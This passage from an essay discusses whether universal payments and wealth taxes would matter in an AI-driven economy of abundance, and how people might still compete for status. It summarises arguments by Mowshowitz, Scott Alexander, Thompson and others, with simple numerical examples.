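Ben Thompson complained that worries about a world of plenty are mostly about having less than other people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson also expects people's idea of property to change considerably as things become abundant. If it does, owning a fortune might bring less status than it does now. Nobody can test that prediction yet, and the Harvard survey suggests that people who already have plenty still care about rank.

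Scott Alexander was answering an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that imagines a much richer and more unequal Norway. Everybody there lives well, but because AI is better at everything, people without capital can compete only in "local social and political games". An important person would be someone whose uncle had worked at OpenAI before AI took over.

Alexander replies that people might compete for prestige goods, such as old artefacts or land on Earth, but he doesn't think this would be a particularly harmful kind of inequality. He suggests that the rich might live on different planets, so that most people never met anyone richer than themselves, or that people could move into virtual worlds where they were the richest person. He admits that these are science-fiction scenarios nobody can prove.

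Alexander also shows how equal payments could produce new inequality. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year, and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year of an AI boom. Someone who invests half of the payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. That growth is wildly optimistic, but ordinary returns would create a smaller gap in the same way.

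No Set Gauge also assumes that people would lose interest in what other people make unless they knew the maker personally. The experiment with art prints suggests that some would still care. But that experiment took place while AI art was new, and people may feel differently after living with it for decades.

### What money still changes

People would still need payments for food and housing even if everyone competed for status. Payments could also make people more independent. Without them, Mowshowitz argues, people with no wages or capital would have to rely on charity. People who rely on charity have to keep their donors happy, but a legal right to a payment would let them turn down a patron or leave a cruel relative. This works only if the payment is large enough to live on and legislators can't easily cut it, as Alaska's legislators can.

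Mowshowitz thinks that how well people live matters much more than how they rank, and would happily let someone else own a galaxy in exchange for a thousand times more wealth and no ageing. He cites a review in *Nature* of many studies, which concluded that economic inequality doesn't necessarily harm people's well-being or mental health. This is evidence against the idea that rank is all that matters, but the studies cover societies where most people can still work and hope to move up. A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that the better question is whether very unequal societies remain stable.

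Money also buys some kinds of status and power, so taxing it can narrow the gaps in both. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets, but Mowshowitz quotes him as conceding that some have now tilted elections, paid for pardons or bought news media. A modest tax wouldn't stop this. Someone worth $200 billion who paid a 5% tax would still have $190 billion, and 0.2% of that would pay for the whole campaign against California's tax. A tax could therefore fund generous payments and still leave the richest people with most of their political influence.

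Competition for rank is also a reason to tax the rich, as Frank has argued. Suppose two billionaires each want the longer yacht, and one builds a 100-metre yacht and the other a 90-metre one. If a tax makes each build a yacht half as long, they still come first and second, and the government has money to spend on everyone else. This works only if the tax covers both. If one lives in a country without the tax, the untaxed one gets the longer yacht, and the other has a reason to move there.

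People can also compete in many rankings at once. A single contest among 1,000 people has one winner, but if they split into 100 clubs of ten, there are 100 winners. If each person joins five such clubs and has an equal chance of winning each, about 41% of people come first in at least one. But some clubs carry more prestige than others, and people who win at one thing often win at others. Online media may make local success feel less important, because everyone can see the best in the world.

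No study has tested whether such clubs could replace the status people now get from work. Retired people live on incomes that don't depend on a job, and many find standing in their families, churches and sports clubs. But most of them had careers first, so they are a poor guide to how people would feel if they had never had the chance of a career.
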